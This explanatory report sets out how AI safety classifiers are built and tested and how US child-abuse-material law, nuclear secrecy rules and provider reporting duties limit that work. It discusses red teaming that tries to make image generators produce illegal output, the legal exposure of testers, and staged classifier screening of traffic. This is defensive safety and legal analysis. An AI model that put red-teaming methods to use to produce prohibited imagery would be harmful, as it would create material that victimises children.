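# Legal barriers to AI companies building their own classifiers for child sexual abuse material and nuclear weapons information

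## How a safety classifier is built and where the law intervenes

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, outputs or files as harmful or benign, so that a larger system can block, flag or report the harmful ones. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators run these classifiers alongside the main model, often with a separate one for each kind of harm. To build most classifiers, engineers gather thousands of harmful examples and thousands of harmless ones, then train the model to tell them apart.

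The law restricts examples of two kinds of harmful content. United States criminal law forbids almost everyone to hold or make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and much information about nuclear weapons falls into a legal category of secrets called Restricted Data. A company that wants to detect either kind still has to build and test a detector, and the law restricts different steps of that work for each.

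### Prompts, outputs and uploaded files

A classifier can check a prompt before the main model answers, the output as the model produces it, and any uploaded files. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once on the company's chatbot, each checking for one type of violation. When one flags a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in narrow cases, stop it. Staff may also warn the user or close the account. The company separately checks uploaded images against databases of known CSAM.

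Running a large model over every message is expensive, so companies screen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related conversations. In one version, a classifier that used little compute read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one that used more. It was acceptable for the first classifier to flag too much, because a flag only led to a closer check. OpenAI does something similar for biology and self-harm. For its image and video generators, a slower reasoning model checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe results as they form.

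### How engineers improve an ordinary filter

Payment fraud detection shows how engineers normally improve a classifier when none of the data is illegal. The payments company Stripe runs a filter called Radar, which scores each payment on more than 1,000 characteristics in under a tenth of a second. Stripe's *How we built it*, by the engineer Ryan Drapeau, describes how the team studies past attacks in detail and writes reports on them. Engineers look for signals that could have revealed the fraud, such as a pattern in throwaway email addresses, turn each promising signal into a new input, and measure whether the filter improves. New inputs don't always improve it. For example, one that recorded whether a business was under a distributed attack helped less than the team expected, because the model had already learned the pattern from the data.

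Fraud and spam classifiers also get labels from ordinary use. When a cardholder disputes a charge, Stripe's Radar receives the label automatically, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. Gmail's spam filter similarly learns from users who mark messages as spam (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*). Stripe retrains its custom fraud models as customers and fraud patterns change. All of this work depends on engineers being free to keep and look at the fraudulent charges and spam.

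Two numbers describe how well such a filter works. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items it catches. The false positive rate is the share of benign items it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses. Accuracy is little use when harm is rare. If 1% of items are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate, as Google points out in its guide for machine-learning developers.

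Even a small false positive rate also matters when the thing being detected is rare. Drapeau says that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of good payments. In a million payments, there would be about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block about 1,000 good payments. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes.

### Which steps need real harmful examples

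*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its text moderation classifier. The technology has advanced since then, but a company still has to go through the same steps.

Building a classifier starts with a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. Developers can write the first draft without any harmful examples. OpenAI divided sexual content into four grades, from medical or educational material to sexual content involving minors, partly because finer categories reduce disagreement among the people who apply them. Later drafts depended on real cases. Staff met regularly to discuss ambiguous samples, including ones on which outside labellers and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed, and then rewrote the instructions.

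Collecting examples is where real harmful material normally comes in, and it is hard to find even when it is legal. In a sample of user prompts, OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% and threatening hate speech in 0.017%. The team therefore let the current version of the classifier help choose what people should label next, favouring items that it scored as probably harmful or was least sure about. For text involving sexual content and minors, this raised the share of harmful items in the selection from 0.24% to 2.42%. In a batch of 2,000 that means about 48 useful examples instead of 5. (These were texts. The federal child pornography statutes concern visual depictions.)

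Companies can also have a model write the examples. Markov and colleagues did this with GPT-3 for categories where they had almost no examples, and newer projects build whole training sets this way. Anthropic generates synthetic data from a "constitution", a set of written rules that allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with a corpus of about 1.26 million prompts, also generated from a constitution. Of these, 35% are harmful and 48% are borderline but harmless prompts that teach the classifier what not to flag.

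Synthetic data removes the need to find harmful examples, but someone still has to create them, which can itself be illegal. Using lawful proxy data in place of restricted data avoids that problem, but it only helps if the results also hold for the restricted data.

Labelling requires a person to view the material, usually more than once. For each category, OpenAI's auditors rechecked 10 items that labellers had marked as harmful and 10 that the model had scored as probably harmful. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged items where the model's result differed from the human label. If more than 30% of an audited portion of the flagged items were mislabelled, people relabelled all of the flagged items. Labels can also be systematically wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, cites a study in which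 most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age, which is a serious bias when the label depends on apparent age.

Nobody has to look at the items to train a classifier, but a computer has to process them or something derived from them, such as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a file, and files with similar content tend to get similar lists. Engineers can train a classifier on these lists. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, that US providers may in certain cases be allowed to extract embeddings from CSAM they detect on their own platforms and train on those. A computer still has to process the original file once to extract the embedding.

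OpenAI's experiments give some idea of how much real examples help a classifier. Markov and colleagues trained one on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's live traffic. They tested each version on live traffic and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it caught harmful items without raising false alarms.

| Training data | Self-harm | Sexual content involving minors (text) |
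|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Public, synthetic and live traffic | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The table shows a large jump for self-harm, but it probably understates what synthetic data can do today. The team aimed the synthetic examples at known weaknesses rather than at every category, and GPT-3 produced much worse text than current models do.

One newer design doesn't need a training set for each harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and a piece of content and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading model where developers have too few examples, but says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better. The policy-reading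 model is also slow and expensive to run on all content.

A developer who trains a classifier on nothing harmful still has to test whether it works, and measuring its two error rates requires very different data. The false positive rate can be measured without any weapons secrets, using only benign data, which every company has plenty of. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

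Measuring the detection rate, however, requires someone to supply truly harmful items, since the rate is the share of them that the classifier catches. A handful is not enough, because a classifier that misses 3% of harmful items will still catch every item in a set of 100 about one time in twenty. In discussing detectors of AI-generated content, NIST adds that a test is most informative when its data resemble what the tool will encounter in use, so testing on clumsy imitations would reveal little about how well the classifier detects real material.

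Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. OpenAI's testers found, for instance, that the early moderation model gave high hate scores to harmless sentences containing the word "black", including one about cats. Red teamers can start without a collection of harmful examples, but a successful attack on a generative model produces harmful output, which could be a new illegal image if the model is an image generator. Kale and colleagues write that directly prompting a model to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States, and that developers report either testing substitute concepts or skipping such tests.

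After release the cycle repeats, as it does at Stripe. Users change their behaviour, the classifier misses things, and engineers study the misses and retrain it. This step needs real examples as much as the original data collection did, and they must be recent. A team that cannot open the missed items may learn from user reports that something got through, but it will struggle to work out what the misses have in common.

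### Known files and new files

For images and videos, companies can avoid part of this work by using hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known material. A company can then recognize a known abuse image without keeping a copy for comparison. Thorn explains that a hash is a string of numbers that an algorithm computes from the file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash still matches after someone resizes or compresses the picture. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual hashes. The developer needs matching software and a list of hashes, which comes from hotlines with authority to receive and process CSAM reports, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the United Kingdom.

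Hash matching can detect an image only after someone has found it, confirmed what it is and added its hash to a list, so it misses newly generated images. Image classifiers address this gap because they can identify material that is newly made or has not circulated widely, as Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains. IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online* likewise lists the detection of known and previously unknown material as separate tasks.

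OpenAI's Moderation API, which checks content for developers, handles both text and images, but its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. For new images, the guide refers developers to classifiers from Thorn and Google. OpenAI doesn't explain why the category excludes images, but the legal difficulty of building an image version is an obvious possible reason.

### Forbidden objects and restricted information

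CSAM law and nuclear secrecy law obstruct this work for different reasons. CSAM law forbids almost everyone to possess or create the images, and good intentions make little difference. Nuclear secrecy law restricts who may know certain information and pass it on. People with the right clearance may read it, store it and write more of it, but legal problems arise when it reaches someone without authorization. Kale and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe CSAM as the only media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States, and they note that access to it, unlike access to government secrets, does not depend on security clearance.

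Officials can restate a nuclear secret in less detail until it is fit to share with a company. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern nuclear weapons development, at a classification level the company could receive. Nobody can restate an abuse image in this way, and the nearest substitutes are hashes and, in some cases, embeddings.

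Labelling also presents different problems for the two kinds of material. A reviewer can often judge a suspected abuse image at a glance, but the company may have no right to keep the image for labelling. A reviewer without a security clearance can read a text about nuclear weapons but can't tell whether it is accurate or whether the government treats it as secret.

A company therefore needs to know whether each law lets it collect examples, label them, train on them, generate new ones, and inspect the ones its classifier got wrong. The same law can allow some of these steps and forbid others. As Kale and colleagues read US law, a hotline may hold CSAM and train a classifier on it but may not generate any, while law enforcement may do all three. On the same reading, an AI developer may use the hashes, may hold or train on the material only in a few narrow cases, and may never generate it.

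## United States criminal law on holding and making child sexual abuse material

Four sections of Title 18 of the U.S. Code are the main laws that keep an AI developer from collecting or generating abuse images. Sections 2251, 2252 and 2252A cover images of sexually exploited children. Section 1466A covers obscene images of children, including children who do not exist. All four apply to "any person", and none makes an exception for research, safety testing or training detectors. States also have their own laws.

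### The offences and their penalties

Section 2251 of the U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022) punishes people who use a real child to make sexual images. A first offence carries 15 to 30 years in prison, and UNODC's *Database of Legislation* gives a range of 35 years to life for someone with two or more earlier convictions. Classifier work involves no contact with children, so the chapter's other sections matter more to a developer.

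Section 2252 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids people to transport, receive, distribute, sell or possess sexually explicit images made using a real minor. Section 2252A, which Congress added in 1996, forbids much the same acts for a wider class of images, including some computer-generated ones. Since 2008 both sections have also applied to anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" such an image. A person can therefore commit the offence by viewing an image on someone else's server without saving a copy.

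| Conduct | Section | State of mind | Prison term, first offence | Where it could arise in classifier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a real child to make an image | 2251 | Purpose of producing the image | 15 to 30 years | Nowhere |
| Receiving, distributing or transporting | 2252, 2252A | Knowing | 5 to 20 years | Collecting examples, sending them to a vendor |
| Possessing, or accessing to view | 2252, 2252A | Knowing; for access, also intent to view | Up to 10 years; up to 20 if a child is prepubescent or under 12 | Storing a training set, labelling |
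| Altering an image to show an identifiable child | 2252A(a)(7) | Knowing, with intent to distribute | Up to 15 years | Making test images to share |
| Producing, distributing or receiving an obscene image | 1466A(a) | Knowing | 5 to 20 years | Red teaming an image generator |
| Possessing an obscene image | 1466A(b) | Knowing | Same as for possession above | Keeping the output of a test |

An attempt or a conspiracy carries the same penalty as the completed offence. Anyone harmed by conduct that section 2252A or 1466A forbids can sue for compensatory and punitive damages. Each federal offence requires a link to interstate commerce, but using the internet or a laptop that has crossed a state line is usually enough.

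The word "knowingly" is the main protection for someone who finds this material by accident. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read the word in section 2252 to mean that a defendant must know that the images are sexually explicit and show a minor. The offence doesn't require a bad motive, so a researcher who knows what a file shows and keeps it to train a detector has all the knowledge required. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, describes the knowing possession of real abuse images as "tantamount to a strict liability offense". A good purpose may influence whether prosecutors bring charges or how a judge sentences, but it doesn't make the possession lawful.

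### The defence for fewer than three images

Congress provided a defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to them. The defence is unavailable if the person kept any of the images or let anyone other than law enforcement see them.

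The number seems to be left over from an older version of section 2252, which made possession a crime only for someone with three or more items. In 1998 Congress lowered the threshold to one and added the defence for people with fewer than three.

A training set cannot meet these conditions. It contains thousands of images, the developer has to keep them throughout training and retraining, and labellers have to view them. Even a set of two images would fail, because the developer would have to destroy it or hand it over before using it.

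The defence is also limited to possession and access. A developer who knowingly downloads two images has also received them, and receipt carries a five-year minimum sentence and has no equivalent defence. Section 2252 counts "matters" containing images, so a defendant might argue that a whole disk is a single matter, but prosecutors could charge under section 2252A, which counts images.

### Which images count

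Section 2256, the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* 110, defines "child pornography" as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets at least one of three tests:

- its production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct;
- it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable from", an image of a minor engaging in that conduct;
- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in that conduct.

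A minor is anyone under 18. Sexually explicit conduct covers real and simulated sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, so nudity alone does not qualify. An image is indistinguishable from one of a real minor if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor, but this definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. An identifiable minor is a real person whom a viewer could recognize, for instance by the face or a birthmark, though prosecutors do not have to prove who that person is.

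A photorealistic AI image can meet the second test even if the child is invented. A sexual deepfake of a real child, which lawyers call a "morphed" image, meets the third. Pfefferkorn argues that an AI image can also meet the first test if the model that made it was trained on photographs of real abuse, because its production then "involves the use of" an abused child. Her case is good, but she presents it as an argument about how courts are likely to rule, not as settled law.

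Section 2252A appears to make it a crime merely to possess morphed images. Its possession offence covers all "child pornography", which by definition includes morphed images, and the Fifth Circuit upheld a possession conviction for such images in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). Pfefferkorn reads the section more narrowly, as punishing people who distribute morphed images or make them in order to distribute them, but not people who only possess them. A company would be unwise to rely on that reading.

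### Obscenity, real children and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*

The First Amendment limits Congress's power to ban images. It does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children, but the Supreme Court has given different reasons for excluding each.

*Miller v. California* (1973) set the three-part test for obscenity. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The work must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Courts apply the first and third parts to the work as a whole.

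In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Court held that states could ban sexual images of real children whether or not they were obscene, because making them involves abusing a child, circulating them deepens the harm, and selling them creates a motive to make more. In Pfefferkorn's example, a news photograph of a soldier abusing a child might have serious value and still be banned under *Ferber*.

The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state cannot punish a person merely for having obscene films at home, but in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it refused to extend that protection to sexual images of real children.

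In 1996 Congress extended the definition of child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Kennedy wrote for five justices that virtual images record no crime and create no victims in their production, so the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply. The ban was also not an obscenity law, because it did not include the *Miller* test for obscenity.

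The government offered several other reasons for the ban. It argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, but the Court answered that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because children might see it. The government also argued that the images encouraged abusers, but the Court found the connection to any actual crime too remote. Finally, the government claimed that virtual and real images belonged to the same market. The Court doubted this, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer picture would sell just as well.

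The government's last argument, which has held up best, was that defendants would claim real images were virtual and prosecutors would struggle to prove otherwise. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but suggested that a narrow ban might be justified if technology ever made cases involving real children impossible to prove.

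### The PROTECT Act

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which took two approaches. First, it replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two phrases, and when she wrote, no court had ruled on whether the new wording was constitutional. Earlier virtual images were rarely realistic enough for the question to arise.

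The Act also rewrote a defence in section 2252A for defendants who can show that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The defence applies to charges such as receipt, distribution and possession, but not to images of an identifiable child. The defendant must give notice at least 14 days before trial. For an AI image, the defence could depend on what was in the model's training data, which someone testing another company's model may be unable to find out.

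The second approach was section 1466A of the U.S. Code, titled *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor depicted does not exist. Courts have repeatedly upheld its main provisions because they require the image to be obscene. Another provision covers certain graphic images that lack serious value, even if they do not meet the rest of the *Miller* test, but prosecutors almost never use it.

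Prosecutors have rarely used section 1466A. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn found 138 court decisions citing it, compared with 7,475 citing section 2252A. She suggests that this may be because proving obscenity takes extra work, and that prosecutors may use section 1466A more often as it becomes harder to prove that a child in a picture is real.

Pfefferkorn argues that most, but not all, sexually explicit images of children would be obscene. The Eleventh Circuit recognized a very narrow exception for some inoffensive images of older teenagers in *United States v. Dean* (2011), and the Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over one simple drawing in *United States v. Arthur* (2022). A company can't rely on either ruling when it doesn't know what its model will produce.

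### *United States v. Anderegg*

The first major appeals court ruling to apply these precedents to a modern image generator's output was *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), issued on August 25, 2026. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on a laptop, used it to make hundreds of sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They say Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the account to NCMEC. The government concedes that the images show no actual child.

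Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the possession count, but the other charges remain. The government appealed, and three judges of the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal.

Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning in full. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had moved in interstate commerce. The judges pointed out that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. They also rejected the claim that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults, because that decision depended on the privacy of the home, not the content of the films.

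The government then argued that obscene virtual images endanger real children, so the case should follow *Osborne*. It relied largely on reasons the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002: grooming, encouragement of abuse, the market for real images, and the difficulty of proof. The panel admitted misgivings because AI images have become so realistic, but held that only the Supreme Court could change its own precedents.

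In a separate opinion, Judge Lee and one colleague invited the Supreme Court to give more guidance in a suitable case. They also raised an argument that the government had not made. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators, and argued that if developers want real images to train on, virtual images might increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, November 2026) also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

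The ruling gives AI companies very little protection. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerns an individual's possession of obscene virtual images at home, not in an office or data centre. It also does not protect anyone who produces such images, even at home, because *Stanley* concerned only possession.

### Scraped datasets, labellers, cartoons, text and model weights

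Suppose a developer downloads millions of pictures from the web and later learns that a few hundred show abuse. Until then, the developer has not knowingly received or possessed those files, although courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. Once a scan or an outside report identifies the files, keeping them is plainly an offence, and there are too many for the three-image defence. Promptly deleting or reporting them would make a prosecution unlikely, but the statutes don't guarantee immunity, and a provider may also have duties to report and preserve the files.

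A labeller who opens a file because software has marked it as probable CSAM expects to see abuse and opens the file to look, which comes very close to the wording of the access offence. Someone who comes across an abuse image by surprise while working through ordinary pictures is in a better position, because they did not knowingly open it in order to view it. A lawyer could argue that suspicion falls short of knowledge for the first flagged file, but this would be much harder to argue for the hundredth.

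The three-image defence might help a labeller who opens one or two abuse images and reports them promptly. It would not help with a routine quality check like OpenAI's, which would involve opening far more than two. Staff who review files under the federal reporting law are in a different legal position from a contractor labelling a training set.

A wholly fictional cartoon that shows no identifiable child generally falls outside section 2252A's definition of child pornography, because the "indistinguishable" test excludes cartoons. It can still be illegal under section 1466A if it is obscene. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Counsel Stack), the Eighth Circuit considered a conviction for receiving obscene anime images and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected them because the children were fictional. *Seaton* does not conflict with *Anderegg*, because *Seaton* concerned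 receipt and *Anderegg* concerned possession at home. A company that collects obscene cartoons to train a classifier is receiving them.

A written story with no images falls outside sections 2252 and 1466A and the definition of child pornography in section 2256, because all three require a visual depiction. A company therefore has much more freedom to build a text classifier than an image classifier. But text that advertises or solicits illegal images can violate section 2252A. General obscenity law can also apply to words alone, as the Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), so sending obscene stories across state lines carries some risk.

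**Model weights trained on illegal images.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Section 2256 counts stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image" as a visual depiction, which raises the question of whether an image generator's weights could be CSAM. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, treat this as unresolved. They point out that a model's weights encode something learned from many pictures, unlike a zip file, which corresponds exactly to the pictures inside it.

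A classifier's weights fit the definition less well than a generator's because a classifier labels pictures and is not built to recreate them from the labels. Even if the weights are lawful, the developer may have committed an offence by holding the training images. There is no general federal offence of creating a tool for making CSAM, but Mai and colleagues describe state laws that cover some tools. Texas bans developing or distributing AI systems with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee bans tools designed to produce it, which is not the purpose of a detector.

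### Is red teaming with simulated images illegal?

Kale and colleagues state that prompting a model for CSAM is illegal. This is too broad as a description of the law, though it is sound practical advice for companies testing image generators.

The statement is most accurate for obscene images. A tester who knowingly gets a model to produce an obscene picture of a child violates section 1466A(a), even if the child does not exist and the tester does not intend to share the picture. The three-image defence does not apply to production. The tester could argue that the picture is not obscene because it has serious scientific value as part of a safety test, and Mai and colleagues describe obscenity as a judgment that depends on context. But the jury would see the picture, and relying on that argument would be extremely risky.

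Images of identifiable children also carry legal risk. A tester who makes a sexual deepfake of a real child and sends it to a colleague or vendor has distributed it, and cannot use the defence for images made without an actual minor. Most federal appeals courts that have considered morphed images have held that the First Amendment does not protect them. Section 2252A does not separately punish making such an image without intent to distribute it, but keeping the image would probably be illegal possession.

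The law is more favourable to the tester when an image is photorealistic, wholly fictional and not obscene. Prosecutors could still bring a charge, because the image meets the "indistinguishable" test, but the tester could rely on *Free Speech Coalition* and on the defence that no actual minor was involved. Pfefferkorn expects courts to protect such an image as long as the model's training data contained no real abuse photographs. However, a red team would struggle to stay within this category, because it can't know in advance whether an output will be obscene and may not know what is in the training data.

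If the model refuses, the tester has neither produced nor possessed an image. No federal statute makes typing such a prompt a crime in itself. Prosecutors would have to show an attempt, which generally requires intent to commit the offence and a substantial step towards it. A tester could say they hoped the model would refuse. Prosecutors could reply that the tester asked for the picture to see whether the model would make it, and was prepared to receive it. They might also argue that the prompt "solicits" illegal material under section 2252A, although it is unclear whether that word covers a request to a machine.

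A test that can produce only text avoids the image statutes. A test that uses harmless substitutes also avoids them, unless the model returns an illegal image. If that happens unexpectedly, the tester has not knowingly produced the image, but any further handling of it is done with knowledge of what it is.

Mai and colleagues confirm that the United States has no exemption for approved testers, and the Justice Department declared after Anderegg's arrest that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". Prosecutors may well have no interest in charging a careful safety team, but a company's lawyers have to weigh the low chance of prosecution against the minimum sentence of five years that the employee who ran the test would face if convicted.

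## What a company may do with abuse material it finds on its own service

An online service that finds an abuse image has to hold it long enough to report it, but knowingly holding such an image is normally a crime. Congress addressed this conflict in three sections of Title 18. Section 2258A sets out what online services must report and keep, section 2258B protects them from liability for doing so, and section 2258C governs the hashes and other data that NCMEC may send them.

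These sections apply to a "provider", which broadly means a service that lets people send messages or that stores or processes files for the public. A company whose chatbot accepts uploads very likely qualifies. A company that only trains models on scraped data probably does not, in which case it has neither the duty to report nor the protection.

### From a flag to a report

Federal law (section 2258A, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*) does not require providers to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for abuse material. But once a provider has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence, it must report them "as soon as reasonably possible".

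Section 2258A does not define "actual knowledge". A hash match with a confirmed abuse image is strong evidence of what a file shows, while a classifier's score is only an estimate. Once a trained reviewer opens the file and recognizes abuse, the company clearly has actual knowledge. *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, a guide from the law firm Traverse Legal, warns that the more prompts and outputs a company inspects, the more it may have to report.

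The report goes to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes reports on to law enforcement. The company must give its contact details and the facts that point to an offence. Under Section 2258A, it has "sole discretion" over whether to add details such as the user's identity, the time of the upload or the image itself. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends including the file, the prompt, any hashes and whether the image appears to be AI-generated. It also recommends one report per user or incident, because a separate report for every file creates extra work for investigators.

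The offences that trigger the duty to report include those in sections 2252 and 2252A but not those in section 1466A, the obscenity provision. A photorealistic AI image can therefore trigger the duty, but an obscene cartoon of an invented child generally does not. Providers may also report signs that a listed offence is "planned or imminent", which might cover a user who keeps asking for abuse images after the model refuses.

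### Why it matters whether a person opened the file

Jasper (2022) writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known material. Google's AI also flagged new images, and trained staff checked each one before Google reported it.

This check can affect a later prosecution. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. It does not restrict private companies, and police may repeat a search a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. If a Google employee opened a photograph, an officer can usually open it too without a warrant. MCDAA, an association of criminal defence lawyers, lists decisions from seven federal appeals courts that support this rule.

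Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit held that a hash match may give police grounds for a warrant but does not replace one, because nobody at Google had looked at Maher's file. The Fourth Circuit also required a warrant in a March 2026 case about Google Drive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026).

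The Eleventh Circuit (2026) took the opposite view in July, holding that Google's automated match was itself a private search and that police learned nothing important by opening the file. *CA11*, a post on a Fourth Amendment law blog, lists the Fifth and Sixth Circuits as agreeing and the Ninth as disagreeing. The D.C. Circuit (2026) avoided the question two weeks later, upholding a conviction because a magistrate judge had authorized police to open the files.

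Even courts in the same state can disagree about whether police need a warrant to view a file that a company has found. In September 2025 a federal trial court in Wisconsin ruled that investigators had violated the Fourth Amendment by viewing a file that no company employee had seen. It also refused to excuse them for acting in good faith, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). Four months later the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that police needed no warrant after a hash match. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), one justice objected that the ruling "sanctions greater government intrusion in reliance on private companies' technological tools".

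A Fourth Amendment violation does not always prevent a conviction. Lexipol, a police training company, explains that the defendant in the Fourth Circuit case remained convicted because the court declined to exclude the later evidence. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) ask the Supreme Court to decide a related question, whether police can rely on a company's terms of service to search a user's files without a warrant.

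These cases concern hash matches, where someone has usually already confirmed that a copy of the image is abuse material. When a classifier flags a new image, perhaps nobody at the company or in the police has seen it. Opening the file would reveal whether the classifier was right, so even the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning might not excuse police from getting a warrant. A company that reports classifier flags without human review therefore risks giving police a file they can't open without a warrant.

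Prosecutors also benefit from companies having no duty to search. If Congress required companies to scan, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and therefore needed warrants. In February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it flagged a user's photos, according to The Law Reporters' *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2026).

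### What the company keeps, and for how long

Once the company submits its report, it must preserve the contents for a year. It must also keep other reasonably accessible files that could provide context, which might include the rest of the conversation. Section 2258A requires the company to store this material in a secure location and limits staff access to what is "necessary to comply with the requirements of this subsection". The company may disclose the reported images only to law enforcement, to NCMEC, or in response to legal process, so it can't send them to a university or an ordinary software vendor to build a classifier.

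Lexaris' *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* gives the text of section 2258B, which adds two duties. A provider must minimize the number of employees with access to the images and permanently destroy an image if a law enforcement agency asks. There is no automatic deletion date, but a company that keeps an image after the year ends needs some other legal basis for doing so.

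Several of these rules date from the U.S. REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*), which took effect on May 7, 2024.

| Rule | Before the REPORT Act | Since the REPORT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Required preservation | 90 days | 1 year |
| Keeping material longer | No specific provision | Voluntary, for stated child-protection purposes |
| Security | Secure location and limited access | The same, plus consistency with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework |
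| Offences to report | Child pornography offences | Also child sex trafficking and enticement |
| Maximum fine, first failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000, or $600,000 for services with under 100 million monthly users |
| Maximum fine, later failures | $300,000 | $1,000,000, or $850,000 for the smaller services |

The fines apply only to a provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, so a company is not fined when its classifier misses an image. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* lists one later amendment to section 2258A, in December 2025, which requires NCMEC to pass on any supplemental data along with a report.

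### Protection from lawsuits and prosecution

Section 2258B bars civil claims and criminal charges "arising from the performance of the reporting or preservation responsibilities" of a provider. It covers employees as well as the company, and it applies in state courts, which matters because states have their own possession laws. A reviewer who opens a flagged photograph to decide whether to report it has a strong claim to this protection.

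A provider loses the protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice or recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury. It is also unprotected if it acts for a purpose "unrelated to the performance of any responsibility or function" under the reporting law, section 2258C or two sections on disclosing users' communications. An employee who copied reported images for personal use, for example, would not be protected.

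The REPORT Act also closed a possible gap in the exceptions to this protection. The protection covered both claims and criminal charges, but the exceptions referred only to "a claim". Congress added "or charge", so a provider that acts for an unrelated purpose can now clearly be prosecuted too. The Act separately protects vendors that work for NCMEC.

### What NCMEC can send back

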